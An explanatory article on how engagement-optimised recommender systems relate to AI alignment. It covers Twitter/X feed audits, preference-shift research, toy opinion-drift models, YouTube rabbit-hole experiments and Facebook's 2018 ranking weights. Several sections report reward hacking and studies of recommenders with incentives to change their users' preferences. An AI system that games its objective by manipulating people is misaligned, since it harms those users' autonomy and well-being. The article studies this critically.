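AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend. One of its oldest concerns is the misspecified goal, where a system achieves the measurable goal engineers set for it, but in a way nobody wanted. Researchers call this reward hacking, and *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) describes work on Goodhart's law as closely related. Many of the field's examples came from simulations or the legend of King Midas, but recommender systems provided one that billions of people were already using.

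In a 2019 essay for the Effective Altruism Forum, Vendrov and Nixon argued that recommenders should serve what users would want if they had more information and more time to think. They also saw recommenders as a test bed for ways of learning from human feedback, because researchers could try them on millions of people and get results quickly. But they saw a danger in partial success, since a feed that suppressed anger would also suppress anger at genocide. They blamed recommenders for addiction, reduced cognitive capacity and political radicalisation. After a reader objected, they added a note in 2021 conceding that the evidence for concrete harms was "quite weak and speculative".

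Others took up the idea. *What are you optimizing for?* (2021) collected cases of companies changing real recommenders to serve values such as well-being, fairness and factual accuracy. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) brought together alignment researchers and specialists in journalism, law and political science. According to CITRIS, a University of California research institute, a team including Micah Carroll, Anca Dragan, Stuart Russell and Dylan Hadfield-Menell studied recommenders that alter the preferences they are supposed to serve. Carroll and Dragan also worked on the Twitter audit described below, with funding from Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI.

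Carvalho's simulation shows how a misspecified goal can go wrong. The simulated people either cooperate or cheat, and when someone's contact cheats, they look for a new one, which the recommender suggests. If the recommender is rewarded for the number of switches, as a proxy for engagement, it can earn a high reward by introducing people to cheats, because they will soon need another introduction. Recommenders trained for engagement usually, but not always, left the simulated society worse off than those trained to promote cooperation.

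The comparison with alignment is imperfect because the designer in the usual alignment story does not want the result, whereas a company funded by advertising may be getting what it wanted. Kleinberg et al. say that a platform whose deeper goal is simply engagement has no inversion problem. Its users may still be badly served, but because of a conflict of interest, which better inference about their wishes would not remove. Facebook's 2018 change involved both problems at different times. At first, the formula did not achieve the company's stated goal. Later, executives knew about the effect but kept much of the formula.

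### What Twitter users said about their own feeds

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) examined whether Twitter's ranked feed departs from what people want by asking 806 American users about individual posts in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten posts in each person's ranked feed, while the researchers used Twitter's data interface to retrieve the ten newest posts from accounts that person followed. The survey showed the posts from both feeds in random order. For each post, participants judged the author's emotions, reported their own, and said whether they wanted to see posts like it. For political posts, they also judged the slant, said whether the author was hostile to the other side, and reported how the post made them feel about each side.

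Comparing the ranked feed with posts from the accounts a user follows separates the effect of the ranking from the effect of the user's choice of accounts. People who follow angry accounts will see angry posts in both.

An earlier version, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), gives the percentages for political posts:

| Share of political posts | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
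| Expressing anger | 52% | 62% |
| Hostile to the author's opponents | 38% | 46% |
| From the reader's own side | 48% | 50% |
| From the opposing side | 11% | 16% |

The published paper reports average effects in standard deviations, which compare a difference with the usual spread of ratings in the chronological feed. Political posts in the ranked feed expressed 0.75 standard deviations more anger than those in the chronological feed, and their readers felt angrier by 0.37. Ranked posts also made readers feel worse about the opposing side, by 0.17, and slightly better about their own, by 0.08. The researchers had expected the ranked feed to make people happier and less angry, because platforms test whether their algorithms keep users coming back. Across all posts, readers did feel happier, by 0.12, but they also felt sadder, more anxious and, by 0.27, angrier.

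When asked what they wanted to see, participants rated the ranked posts only 0.06 standard deviations higher overall than those in a plain chronological feed, and the political ones 0.18 lower. Yet Twitter's own experiments had shown that the ranked feed makes people spend more time on the site. One would expect this combination if the ranking had learned from people's impulsive choices. The differences in ratings are small, however, and the higher overall rating implies that participants preferred the non-political posts that the ranking selected.

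Ranking increased the share of posts from the opposing side by five percentage points and the share from the reader's own side by only two, which is evidence against a simple filter bubble. But many of the ranked posts were hostile, so seeing more of the other side may not have improved anyone's opinion of it.

The participants were crowd workers, 56 per cent of them Democrats, compared with 43 per cent of Twitter users in a national survey. They rated every post, including those they would normally have scrolled past. The study compared two complete feeds, so it cannot establish which part of the ranking caused the difference. During the same fortnight, the technology newsletter Platformer reported that Twitter had built a special system to show people Elon Musk's posts first. Musk called the report false. If it was true, predicted engagement did not alone determine the order.

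### Values and replies on X

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked people about their values in general rather than about individual posts. They recruited 715 American X users in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party, and measured how important each person considered 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and societal security. A language model trained on human annotations then estimated which of these values each post expressed, taking into account that people often disagree about this. The researchers compared the Following feed with the For You feed to see which values made a post from a followed account more likely to be promoted.

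They compared lists of values using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists are in the same order, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. The correlation between people's own values and those in posts from accounts they followed was 0.30, with no difference between the parties. The correlation with the values that X's ranking promoted was −0.15. The table breaks this down by party and adds the posts that people engaged with.

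| Match with the user's stated values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values promoted by the ranking | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| Posts the user liked | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Posts the user reposted | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Posts the user replied to | −0.070 | 0.056 |

X tended to promote posts that expressed tradition, conformity to rules and security, and to demote those that expressed care and concern for others. The negative correlations show the direction in which the ranking pushed, not that the resulting feed opposed its reader's values. If the push was mild, a feed drawn from accounts that closely matched those values may still have matched them fairly well. The measure also excludes posts from accounts the user did not follow.

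Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies explain the push. People like and repost what they agree with, but they sometimes reply to a post because they object to it. In the code Twitter released in 2023, a predicted reply counted 27 times as much as a like. A model that learned from angry replies would show people more posts that anger them, which would lead to more replies.

The evidence for this explanation is thin. The researchers recorded people's own engagement for only 24 hours, which produced 961 usable actions by 149 people. Replies made up 6.8 per cent of engagement, or about 65 replies if that percentage refers to the same actions. The researchers call for a causal test. A popular account, Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), goes much further and says that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. The paper's figures suggest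 the opposite, since likes and reposts, which were far more common than replies, tended to go to posts that matched people's values.

The difference between the parties is better supported, because a second, preregistered study found it again, with a match of −0.199 for Democrats and 0.037 for Republicans. The ranking therefore seems to have worked against Democrats' values while being roughly neutral towards Republicans'. Democrats may have found more to object to on X, where the posts with the most engagement leaned towards Republicans' values, or they may be more willing to reply to posts they dislike. Epstein declined to choose between such explanations when interviewed for 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026).

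Nikita Bier, by then X's former head of product, responded that the study described an old version of the feed. He agreed that the reply prediction had been the largest source of "ragebait" (posts designed to provoke anger), and said that X had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude in July 2026 by giving replies to friends' posts a "15x boost". If true, this is better evidence for the study's explanation than the study's own 65 replies, but Bier gave no measurements. He also said that X no longer favoured replies, although in the weights X published that month, an ordinary reply still counted ten times as much as a like. A reply to a mutual follow was worth 20 points and an ordinary reply 5, so the "15" may have been the difference between them.

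### The case for engagement, and the trouble with asking

Platforms have good reasons to keep using engagement. They can collect it continuously from every user at almost no cost, whereas surveys reach few people and tire those they reach. Engagement is also often informative. In Epstein and colleagues' data, the posts that Democrats reposted matched their values better than posts from the accounts they followed. People usually repost deliberately, because their own followers will see the post. A formula that relied more on reposts and less on replies would still rank by engagement, but it might serve people better.

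Stated preferences also have weaknesses. Economists have traditionally trusted them less than behaviour, because people may give the answer they think the researcher wants and then act differently. A reader who asks for long investigative articles but never opens one gains little from a feed full of them.

Still, asking people what they want can reveal preferences that their clicks don't. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* compared recommendations based on what people actually wanted with recommendations based on what they ideally wanted. People were less likely to choose the ideal recommendations and enjoyed them less, but they felt their time had been better spent and were more willing to pay for the service and use it again. So a company that ranked by ideal preferences might keep its customers even if it got fewer clicks. Some companies already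 do this to a limited extent. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop of 18 experts from seven large platforms, who agreed that many platforms predict users' survey answers and use those predictions in ranking, and that this can help retain users.

Users can also set the goal themselves. Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2025) let people choose how much weight a feed gives to different values. In experiments with 141 and 250 participants, people used these controls to produce feeds that fitted their own values and differed substantially from the engagement-based ones.

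It is less clear whether such feeds would be good for politics. Milli and colleagues used participants' survey answers to build each of them a third feed from the ten posts they most wanted to see. It contained less anger and partisan hostility than Twitter's ranked feed. But nearly all of the improvement came from removing posts by the opposing side and attacks on the reader's own side, so a feed built this way could become an echo chamber. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the ranked feed, and the two feeds did not differ significantly in how they made readers feel about the two sides.

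The Facebook audit found the opposite for race and religion, where people's considered answers were more even-handed than their clicks. Milli and colleagues suggest that people may favour their own political side partly on purpose. Many people who would be ashamed to prefer friends of their own race are probably not ashamed to prefer their own party.

Because the two original feeds overlapped, the test had only about 18 different posts per person from which to fill ten places, and Twitter's algorithm had picked about half of them. Civil posts from the other side may have been scarce. The three possible answers (yes, indifferent and no) also produced many ties, which the researchers first broke at random. When they instead broke ties in favour of posts less hostile to the other side, the feed satisfied people's stated preferences just as well, with much less hostility and no extra tilt towards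 the reader's own side. However, the researchers chose that tie-breaker, and users had not asked for it.

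## How users and the ranking model change each other

Clicks and survey answers both record what people want at one moment, usually after they have read the feed for months or years. If the feed has changed their tastes, neither measure is independent of the system it is used to evaluate.

A platform trains its ranking model on how people respond to posts that the model chose, so users and the model can influence each other in a loop. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) treats users, the recommender and publishers as parts of one such loop, and examines how small differences grow through repeated feedback. For example, if the model predicts one group's tastes badly, it shows those people posts they find dull. They respond to few of them, so the model gets little data to learn from and its predictions stay bad.

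### A taste learned or a taste changed

Suppose a new user of a video site clicks on 30 per cent of the cycling videos they see and 10 per cent of everything else. At first, one in ten of the videos they see is about cycling, and cycling accounts for a quarter of their clicks. The model learns this pattern and raises the share of cycling videos to six in ten, which brings cycling to 82 per cent of their clicks. The user still clicks on each kind of video at the same rate, so the increase comes entirely from the change in what they are shown. Someone looking only at the click log could mistake it for a growing interest in cycling.

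The click rate per showing is a better guide than the share of clicks, though it can mislead too. If it rose from 30 to 50 per cent, the user might have come to like cycling more, or the model might have become better at picking good cycling videos. To tell these apart, the site would have to show the user a random selection of cycling videos early on and again later, and compare the click rates, though few users would want randomly selected videos.

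The average taste of a site's users can also shift because different people are using it. De Pasquale and colleagues simulate 1,000 users in two groups of almost equal size. Members of one group have a 50 per cent chance of getting a recommendation. Members of the other have a 40 per cent chance because they are slightly less interested in the site's content. Anyone who gets no recommendation leaves and is replaced by a newcomer, who is more likely to come from the currently larger group. The less interested group shrinks to a small fraction of the users, although nobody's taste has changed.

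Users' tastes also change. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review psychological research showing that after people choose between two options, they often value the chosen one more and the rejected one less, mostly when their initial preference was weak or uncertain. People with weak or uncertain preferences might well acquire a taste from a feed. But preferences also change with age, hunger and shortage of money, so a change that happens while someone is using a feed may have another cause.

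Many recommendation algorithms assume that tastes are fixed. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025) analyses what happens when such an algorithm serves people whose tastes are drawn towards its recommendations. Under certain conditions the algorithm still learns their tastes correctly, so accurate predictions are not evidence that a system has left its users' tastes unchanged. The long-run outcome depends heavily on how often the algorithm tries something new. An algorithm that mostly repeats what has already worked can push users' preferences apart.

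### A toy model of drift

A simple model shows what such a push requires. Let *x* be a person's opinion on one side of an issue, where 0 is the centre and 1 is the extreme. Suppose each item the person sees moves their opinion a fraction *a* of the way towards the item's position, and the feed always shows the most engaging item, which always lies a distance *d* beyond their current opinion. Then each item moves their opinion by *a* × *d*.

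With x = 0.2, a = 0.1 and d = 0.2, each step is 0.02, so after ten items the opinion has reached 0.4. A user who starts on the other side of the issue, at −0.2, moves equally far in the opposite direction, and the gap between them doubles from 0.4 to 0.8. Neither user has seen anything far from what they already thought.

Now let a share *e* of the items be centrist, at position 0. These pull the opinion back, and they pull harder the further out it is. The expected movement per item is

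a × [(1 − e)d − ex]

which is zero when x = (1 − e)d/e. With d = 0.2, this gives:

| Share of centrist items (e) | Where the opinion settles, on average |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.25 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 |

For e = 0.1, the formula gives 1.8, which is off the scale. No item in the feed can be more extreme than 1, so near the end of the scale the opinion settles at 1 − e, here 0.9. Someone who starts at 0.2 stays there only if half their feed is centrist. How easily people are swayed, *a*, affects only how fast their opinions move. With a quarter of the feed centrist, moving from 0.2 to 0.4 takes about 27 items instead of ten.

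All of the outward movement comes from *d*. If the most engaging item matches the person's view exactly, *d* is 0 and their opinion stays at 0.2 however long they scroll, or drifts to the centre if the feed contains any centrist items. That person is in a filter bubble but is not becoming more extreme. A *rabbit hole*, in which recommendations become more extreme as someone follows them, can occur only if *d* is above zero, and the person's opinion follows only if *a* is above zero too. Both are assumptions of the model, so establishing either requires evidence about real feeds and real people.

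### Where published models put the push

De Pasquale and colleagues use the same rule for how opinions move, on a scale from 0 to 1 whose ends are opposing extremes. Their feed shows everyone above the midpoint an item at 1 and everyone else an item at 0. This amounts to the largest possible *d*, and two people who start at 0.49 and 0.51 end up at opposite ends. If a fifth of the items are random, the person who started at 0.51 should settle at about 0.9, if they stay above the midpoint. In simulations of 100 users over 30 steps, adding random items reduced both polarisation and engagement.

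That trade-off follows from the assumption that people engage most with what they agree with. De Pasquale and colleagues acknowledge that people also engage with things that offend them. They suggest that a feed could lose less engagement by choosing items that bring in a new viewpoint but otherwise suit the user.

Bhagat, Kalyanaraman and colleagues (2021), in *When do recommender systems amplify user preferences?*, a summary of research at Facebook, attribute the shift in preferences to the user instead. They assume that people come to like an item's category slightly more if they already liked it, and slightly less if they did not. Even if no item is more extreme than the person, the process never settles, and a slight initial preference leads to a feed with more and more of the favoured category. This effect, which they call preference amplification, is stronger when the system always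 picks the highest-scoring items than when it chooses more randomly.

They also ran an experiment on a large video service, which ranked videos with borderline nudity lower for users who consistently saw a lot of them. These users then saw fewer such videos, and their overall engagement rose by 2 per cent. The feed had apparently been showing them so many that it reduced their engagement. The result does not show that their taste for these videos had grown, because the feed would also have shown them too many if the system had overestimated a fixed taste.

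In a third model, the push comes from the goal. Mariano and Frasca (2026), in *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, start with people whose opinions would settle down without personalised steering, because each has an inner belief that pulls them back. The designer rewards the recommender for engagement and penalises it for polarisation, for moving people away from where they would otherwise have settled, and for recommending too forcefully. Engagement is the user's opinion multiplied by the position of the recommended item, so strong opinions met with strong recommendations earn the most. With one weight for each of these terms and the paper's other penalties left out, the problem is well behaved if

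polarisation penalty + displacement penalty > (engagement weight)² ÷ (4 × force penalty)

Because the engagement weight is squared, doubling it quadruples the total that the penalties on the left must exceed. If the force penalty is 1, that total is 1 for an engagement weight of 2 and 4 for a weight of 4. When the penalties fall short, the policy with the best score may let opinions grow without limit. In other cases no best policy exists, because another policy always does slightly better. Real opinions do not grow without limit, so this result is better read as a warning about the design than as a forecast. The paper is pure mathematics, and it assumes the recommender can always find an item at any position it needs, however extreme.

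### When a system gains by changing its users

In most of these models, the feed changes people as a side effect of giving them what they already engage with. But a system trained to maximise engagement over a long period can have a direct incentive to change them. Suppose someone clicks on 10 of every 100 items in a varied feed. The system could instead show them 100 items about a topic they don't much care for yet, and get only 8 clicks. If that gives them a taste for the topic, and they click on 14 of every 100 items from then on, the system makes up the lost clicks within 50 more items. Over 1,000 items, it gets 134 clicks instead of 100. A system that counts only the next click would keep showing the varied feed, because that gets more clicks at first.

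Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, give two reasons why some tastes would be worth more to a platform than others. There may be more content to satisfy them, or people with strong tastes may engage more than people with mild ones. The usual measures of engagement don't account for changes in preferences, so a system that completely replaced someone's preferences would count as a success as long as the person kept clicking.

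In one simulation, a recommender trained for long-term engagement made a whole group of users' preferences converge. A short-sighted recommender did the same to a lesser degree, so removing the incentive to pursue long-term engagement reduces the problem without solving it. A third recommender was penalised for moving people away from "natural" shifts, defined as how preferences would develop if recommendations were random. By the study's own measure, the long-term recommender did 35 per cent worse than the short-sighted one, and the short-sighted one did 40 per cent worse than the penalised one.

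Carroll and colleagues accept that their method will penalise some harmless changes. Someone who discovers a love of opera through a good recommendation, for example, has also departed from what a random feed would have produced. Their users were simulated, and they said that nobody had yet measured how much manipulation of this kind happens in practice. It is also unclear how many platforms train their systems with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial, error and reward. Carroll and colleagues cited work on it led by YouTube and Meta, which they said had brought significant gains, but four years later De Pasquale and colleagues described such methods as still largely experimental.

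A company can also create the incentive without meaning to. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) call an incentive hidden if a system could do better by changing its users but its training gives it no way to learn this. To test whether incentives stay hidden, they had a program play a simple game against its own previous move. Defecting earns the program half a point more than cooperating in the present round but lowers its score in the next round by a full point. A program trained only on the present round should defect, and programs trained in the ordinary way almost always did.

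Krueger and colleagues then trained many such programs side by side and repeatedly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. Many of the programs began to cooperate, although each was still learning only from the present round. Programs that had cooperated in the previous round were ahead when they were compared, so they were copied.

On a simulated news site, where readers grew more interested in whatever topic topped the list, the same method also made predictions accurate sooner and changed readers' interests more. The extra change appeared only in systems that predicted more than 60 per cent of clicks correctly, so studying weaker systems may not reveal the problem. One remedy is to rotate the programs between separate groups of users, so that no program benefits from its own earlier influence. This worked in the simple game but not on the news site.

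If a company runs A/B tests for many months and keeps whichever ranking model retains the most users, that alone could select for models that change people, because a model can retain users either by suiting them as they are or by making them easier to suit.

### A ranking that readers build for one another

D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026) tested part of the loop in two experiments, reported in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*. They built a simple news site and recruited Americans to use it. Participants gave their positions on gender policies, vaccination, immigration and climate change. For each topic, they saw ten articles about the same event from outlets across the political spectrum, chose one to read, and said whether they would like or share it.

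In the first experiment, 432 people saw the articles in random order so that the researchers could measure their ordinary habits. People were about 9 per cent more likely to click an article for each place higher it appeared in the list, which made them roughly twice as likely to click it at the top as at the bottom. They also favoured articles that matched their own views. People at either end of the spectrum liked or shared about half of what they read, compared with 30 to 40 per cent for moderates and centrists.

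In the second experiment, 1,534 people saw lists that changed as others used them. Under one rule, everyone saw the same list, and each click added one point to an article. Under the other, left-wing, centrist and right-wing participants had separate lists, and a like or share added 100 points on top of the click. Centrist articles ranked highest under the first rule, with an average position of 2.4 out of 10. Under the second, they fell to 3.9 on the left-wing list and 5.5 on the right-wing list, where articles from the most right-wing outlets averaged 3.2. Among both left-wing and right-wing readers, clicks on the most partisan articles from their own side rose by about 20 per cent, mostly replacing clicks on centrist articles. Centrist readers' choices did not change significantly.

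This could happen without anyone's taste changing. Each participant saw only one list per topic, so habits had no time to form. The most partisan readers liked and shared more, which moved their choices to the top of the list, and less partisan readers on the same side then clicked on those items partly because of their position. In the toy model's terms, some readers' behaviour created a positive *d* for others. A platform's logs would show people reading more partisan news even if everyone, given the old list, would still make the same choices as before.

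The second rule introduced separate lists and a reward for likes and shares together, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of either. In simulations based on the first experiment, separate lists mattered more than the reward. Both changes were also much larger than most platforms would make, since real feeds combine popularity with many other signals. The effect varied by topic. The increase in partisan reading was not statistically significant for climate change, and the distance between what the left and right read did not grow for gender policies. Each combination of topic and rule had only three independent lists, too few for a test that treats each list as one observation. "Extreme" is also a strong word for the outlets that moved up, because the category included every outlet that the news aggregator Ground News rates as plainly left or right, as well as the far left and far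 right.

D'Ignazi and colleagues measured people's clicks but not whether their opinions changed. Their experiments show how a ranking can bring partisan material to less partisan people, which is one part of a rabbit hole, but they cannot show anyone going down one.

### The dispute over rabbit holes

The best-known version of the claim is about YouTube. In 2018 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci wrote in the *New York Times* that its recommendations always seemed to get more extreme, and that it might be "one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century". For this to be true, the recommendations would have to become more extreme as people followed them, and people's opinions would have to shift in the same direction.

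Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, mainly tested whether recommendations change users' political views. They built a copy of YouTube's interface, filled it with real videos and recommendations, and altered more than 130,000 of the recommendations. They recruited 8,883 Americans across four studies. In the first three, people watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose the next from four suggestions, up to a total of five videos. A balanced version offered two suggestions from each side, while a slanted version offered three that agreed with the video just watched and one that did not. Participants answered questions about the issue a week before and straight afterwards.

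The slanted version raised the share of like-minded videos people watched by 6 percentage points among liberals and 12 among conservatives. In one study, moderates who began with a liberal video spent 7.3 minutes longer on the site, where the average visit lasted 23 minutes. The slant hardly changed people's opinions. On a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), its only significant effects were shifts of 0.03 among conservatives and 0.05 among moderates who began with a conservative video, both in the same study of the minimum wage. The studies could reliably detect effects of 0.02 to 0.04.

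These are careful experiments, but the slant changed people's viewing less than "three to one" suggests. A change of twelve percentage points across four choices is about half a video per person. If people move a tenth of the way towards each video they watch, as in the toy model, and the two sides' videos lie at opposite ends of the scale, half a video would shift an opinion by about 0.05. The smaller change in viewing among liberals would shift it by about half that, close to the limit of what the studies could detect. The results rule out large immediate effects but are compatible with each video having a small one.

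The same data contain some sign of such an effect. Moderates who happened to start with a conservative video ended up slightly more conservative than those who started with a liberal one if their later recommendations were slanted. With balanced recommendations, the researchers found no clear difference.

The fourth study tested rabbit holes directly. People watched a fixed sequence of videos that all took the same side on the minimum wage and either stayed equally extreme or became steadily more extreme. The increase made no detectable difference to their opinions, though the side the videos took had a modest effect on moderates. The 1,032 recruits were spread over eight groups, so the study could have missed a small effect, and even extreme videos about the minimum wage may be fairly mild. For ethical reasons, the researchers avoided topics such as white nationalism and vaccine scepticism,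 which feature heavily in the accusations against YouTube.

Most of the evidence that Liu and colleagues review suggests that YouTube's recommendations become only slightly more extreme, or not at all. In their own analysis of video transcripts, extreme videos led to slightly more moderate suggestions. In the toy model, this means *d* was negative for people already at the extremes. However, they collected these recommendations without any viewing history, and a study that used 100,000 automated accounts to imitate users with a history found small increases in extremity. Another study gave automated accounts the histories of real users and found that YouTube soon stopped recommending extreme videos once an account switched to moderate ones. Manoel Ribeiro, a co-author of that study, said that someone who followed the recommendations at random would probably see less radical content than they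 usually do, according to Brown (2024) in *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content*.

Other research suggests that the audience drives the viewing of extreme channels. People who watch these channels tend to subscribe to them already, and many arrive through links on other sites. However, an earlier study found that people who commented on milder channels of the online right were more likely to comment later on more extreme ones. Recommendations that lead viewers toward more extreme videos could produce this pattern, but so could people growing more radical for other reasons and looking for videos to match.

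Much of this evidence dates from after 2019, when YouTube changed its recommendations in response to criticism, so Tufekci may have been right about the site in 2018. Samples of this size could also have missed a small group of unusually susceptible people. The experiments kept the supply of videos fixed, so, like A/B tests, they could not capture changes in what publishers make.

The largest gap in the evidence concerns long-term effects. "We can rule out modest-sized effects on opinion over the short term", Andrew Guess, one of the leaders of the YouTube experiments, told Pavlak (2025), in *Research Record*, adding that anything longer would depend on how quickly persuasion wears off. Suppose each visit shifts an opinion by 0.01, too little for these studies to detect. If half of the accumulated shift fades before the next visit, the total never exceeds 0.02, but if only a twentieth fades,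 it can approach 0.2. The first two studies included another survey about a week after the viewing, which might have helped to measure how quickly the effects fade. Liu, Baum and colleagues (2023) explained in an earlier version of the work, *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization*, that they did not analyse this survey because the one straight after viewing had shown no substantial effect.

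## How ranking changes what gets published

The YouTube experiments used a fixed set of videos. On a real platform, creators can see how many views each video got and plan the next one accordingly. Ranking can therefore change what gets made as well as who sees it, and this affects people who never open a ranked feed. Someone who follows a party in a chronological feed will see more insults if the party has learned that insults do well in ranked feeds.

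A small ranking advantage can have a large effect if it is repeated. Suppose that 10 per cent of the posts on a platform are hostile, and that the ranking gives each of them 1.5 times the audience of any other post. Hostile posts then get 15 views for every 90 that go to the rest, or about 14 per cent. If publishers produce hostile posts in proportion to the views they get, 14 per cent of the next round of posts will be hostile. Each round multiplies the ratio of hostile posts to others by 1.5, so it rises from 1 to 9 at the start to about 0.84 to 1 after five rounds. By then 46 per cent of all posts are hostile, although readers' tastes and the ranking rule have stayed the same.

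| Round | Hostile share if supply fully follows reach | Hostile share if supply moves a fifth of the way |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 14% | 11% |
| 2 | 20% | 12% |
| 3 | 27% | 13% |
| 4 | 36% | 14% |
| 5 | 46% | 15% |

The last column is probably more realistic. Many people who post wedding photos or recipes will not turn to insults to get a bigger audience. Newspapers have subscribers and advertisers to keep, and political parties need votes more than views. The advantage of hostile posts may also shrink as they become more common, because they compete for the same angry readers. If that advantage disappeared once 30 per cent of posts were hostile, the hostile share would stop rising there. The length of a round also matters, because a viral publisher may adjust within days while a party may take until its next campaign.

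### What Facebook wanted in 2018

The fullest record of publishers and political parties adapting to a ranking, or at least saying they did, concerns Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" change of January 2018. Mark Zuckerberg changed product managers' goal from helping people find relevant content to helping them interact with friends and family. He cited research suggesting that passive consumption, especially of video, was worse for people's well-being than contact with others.

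Hagey and Horwitz found a less public motive in internal memos, which was that staff feared users would eventually leave. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and people had been posting less about their own lives for years. An employee in a training video gave both reasons, saying that Facebook had an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies and that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them.

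Publishers could also learn from the public announcement how to adapt. Mosseri warned that Facebook would show less public content, and that pages whose posts drew few reactions or comments could lose the most reach. He added that live videos got six times as many interactions as ordinary ones. Facebook would continue to demote "engagement bait", posts that goad people into commenting, but a publisher could easily conclude that it now needed comments to survive.

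The exact numbers come from internal papers that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, disclosed in 2021. Facebook judged the change by a point system that gave one point for a like and 30 for a significant comment. A message or a reshare with added text also earned 30 points, and an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five. Facebook then applied multipliers that depended on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. Before those multipliers, a post with 300 likes and five significant comments would earn 450 points. A post with 40 likes, 20 angry faces and 30 significant comments would earn 1,040, although far fewer people had responded to it.

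The weights in the ranking formula itself were similar but not identical. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, traced the weight of emoji reactions through the same papers for the *Washington Post*:

| Period | "Angry", in likes | "Love", in likes |
|---|---|---|
| From 2017 | 5 | 5 |
| From 2018 | 4 | 4 |
| During 2020 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| From September 2020 | 0 | 2 |

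In 2017, Facebook told the news site Mashable that reactions counted "a little more than likes". Publishers therefore had to work out how much more from their own results.

The emoji weights may have attracted more attention than they deserve. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objected to the *Post*'s account and retold it as a story about engineers deciding how to weight a new set of signals. The *Post*'s own figures partly support this view. In 2020 people clicked "angry" 429 million times a week, "love" 11 billion times and "like" 63 billion times. Even if each angry click had counted as five likes, the angry clicks would have carried only about 3 per cent as much weight as the likes. But Facebook's data scientists found angry reactions to be "much more frequent" on false or toxic posts about politics and health, so the weight could have mattered a great deal for those posts while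 making little difference to the average feed.

### What researchers and parties told the company

The change partly worked by Facebook's own measures. In tests in August 2018, it slowed the fall in comments and mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day. One memo reported that users found posts shared by close friends and relatives more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances, and that such posts were more trustworthy. But in surveys that summer, many users said the quality of their feeds had declined. Researchers later blamed the heavy weight given to reshares, where they found misinformation and violent content "inordinately prevalent".

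In April 2019, two Facebook researchers reported complaints that European political parties had made to the company. The managers of one Polish party's accounts estimated that the negative share of their posts had risen from half to 80 per cent, and attributed this to the new algorithm. Spanish parties said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. They said they tried to avoid such attacks, but "you use what works". Parties in Taiwan and India made similar complaints.

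The claim that some parties also changed their policies is more serious than the claim about tone, but it is much harder to check because journalists have named neither the parties nor the policies. In testimony published by the Eerste Kamer, the Dutch senate, a witness went further and said that parties felt forced to take positions their own voters disliked. The witness was describing what parties had told Facebook, so the testimony probably repeats the same evidence.

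Parties also had reasons to exaggerate the algorithm's influence. A politician who tells Facebook that its algorithm forced the party to go negative shifts the blame for a nasty campaign and may get better treatment from the company. But a party looks bad when it admits that four-fifths of its posts are negative, and parties in several countries gave similar accounts.

### What Facebook altered, and its reply

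Facebook changed the system in stages. In 2019 staff proposed cutting the value of several emoji reactions, but the company dropped a worldwide version of the plan at the last minute. That year a data scientist also found that some demotions were failing because ranking scores had no upper limit. An average post scored a few hundred, but a few scored as high as a billion, so halving their scores still left them at the top of the feed.

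Facebook then reduced the boost for civic and health posts in spring 2020, and in September it stopped counting angry reactions. According to one internal document, users were as active afterwards as before. The company also stopped counting single-character comments, each previously worth 15 likes, which people had used to game the ranking.

Facebook's public replies mostly addressed its motives. In *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, Clegg (2021), then the company's vice-president of global affairs, called it "just plain false" that the company ignored inconvenient research, and argued that a proposed fix can do more harm than good. He did not discuss the 2018 weights. Lars Backstrom, a vice-president of engineering, conceded more, telling the *Journal* that people would exploit any optimisation in some way, and that for sensitive subjects such as politics, the company had come to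 think the disadvantages of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits.

Meta, Facebook's parent company, made a more specific defence in 2022, after a study of local American party pages. According to Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* (2022), the number of times people shared local Republican parties' posts had doubled relative to local Democratic parties' posts by the first half of 2019, although the Democrats posted more. Nothing similar happened on Twitter. Meta said it was "implausible" that the ranking change was responsible, because the change had reduced the amount of public content in feeds, including posts from parties. But the change could have reduced every party's reach while reducing the reach of quarrelsome posts least. A party that has lost much of its audience may also be more willing to try insults. Kevin Reuning,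 who co-wrote the study, agreed that nobody could identify the cause without access to the algorithm.

### Did the posts really change?

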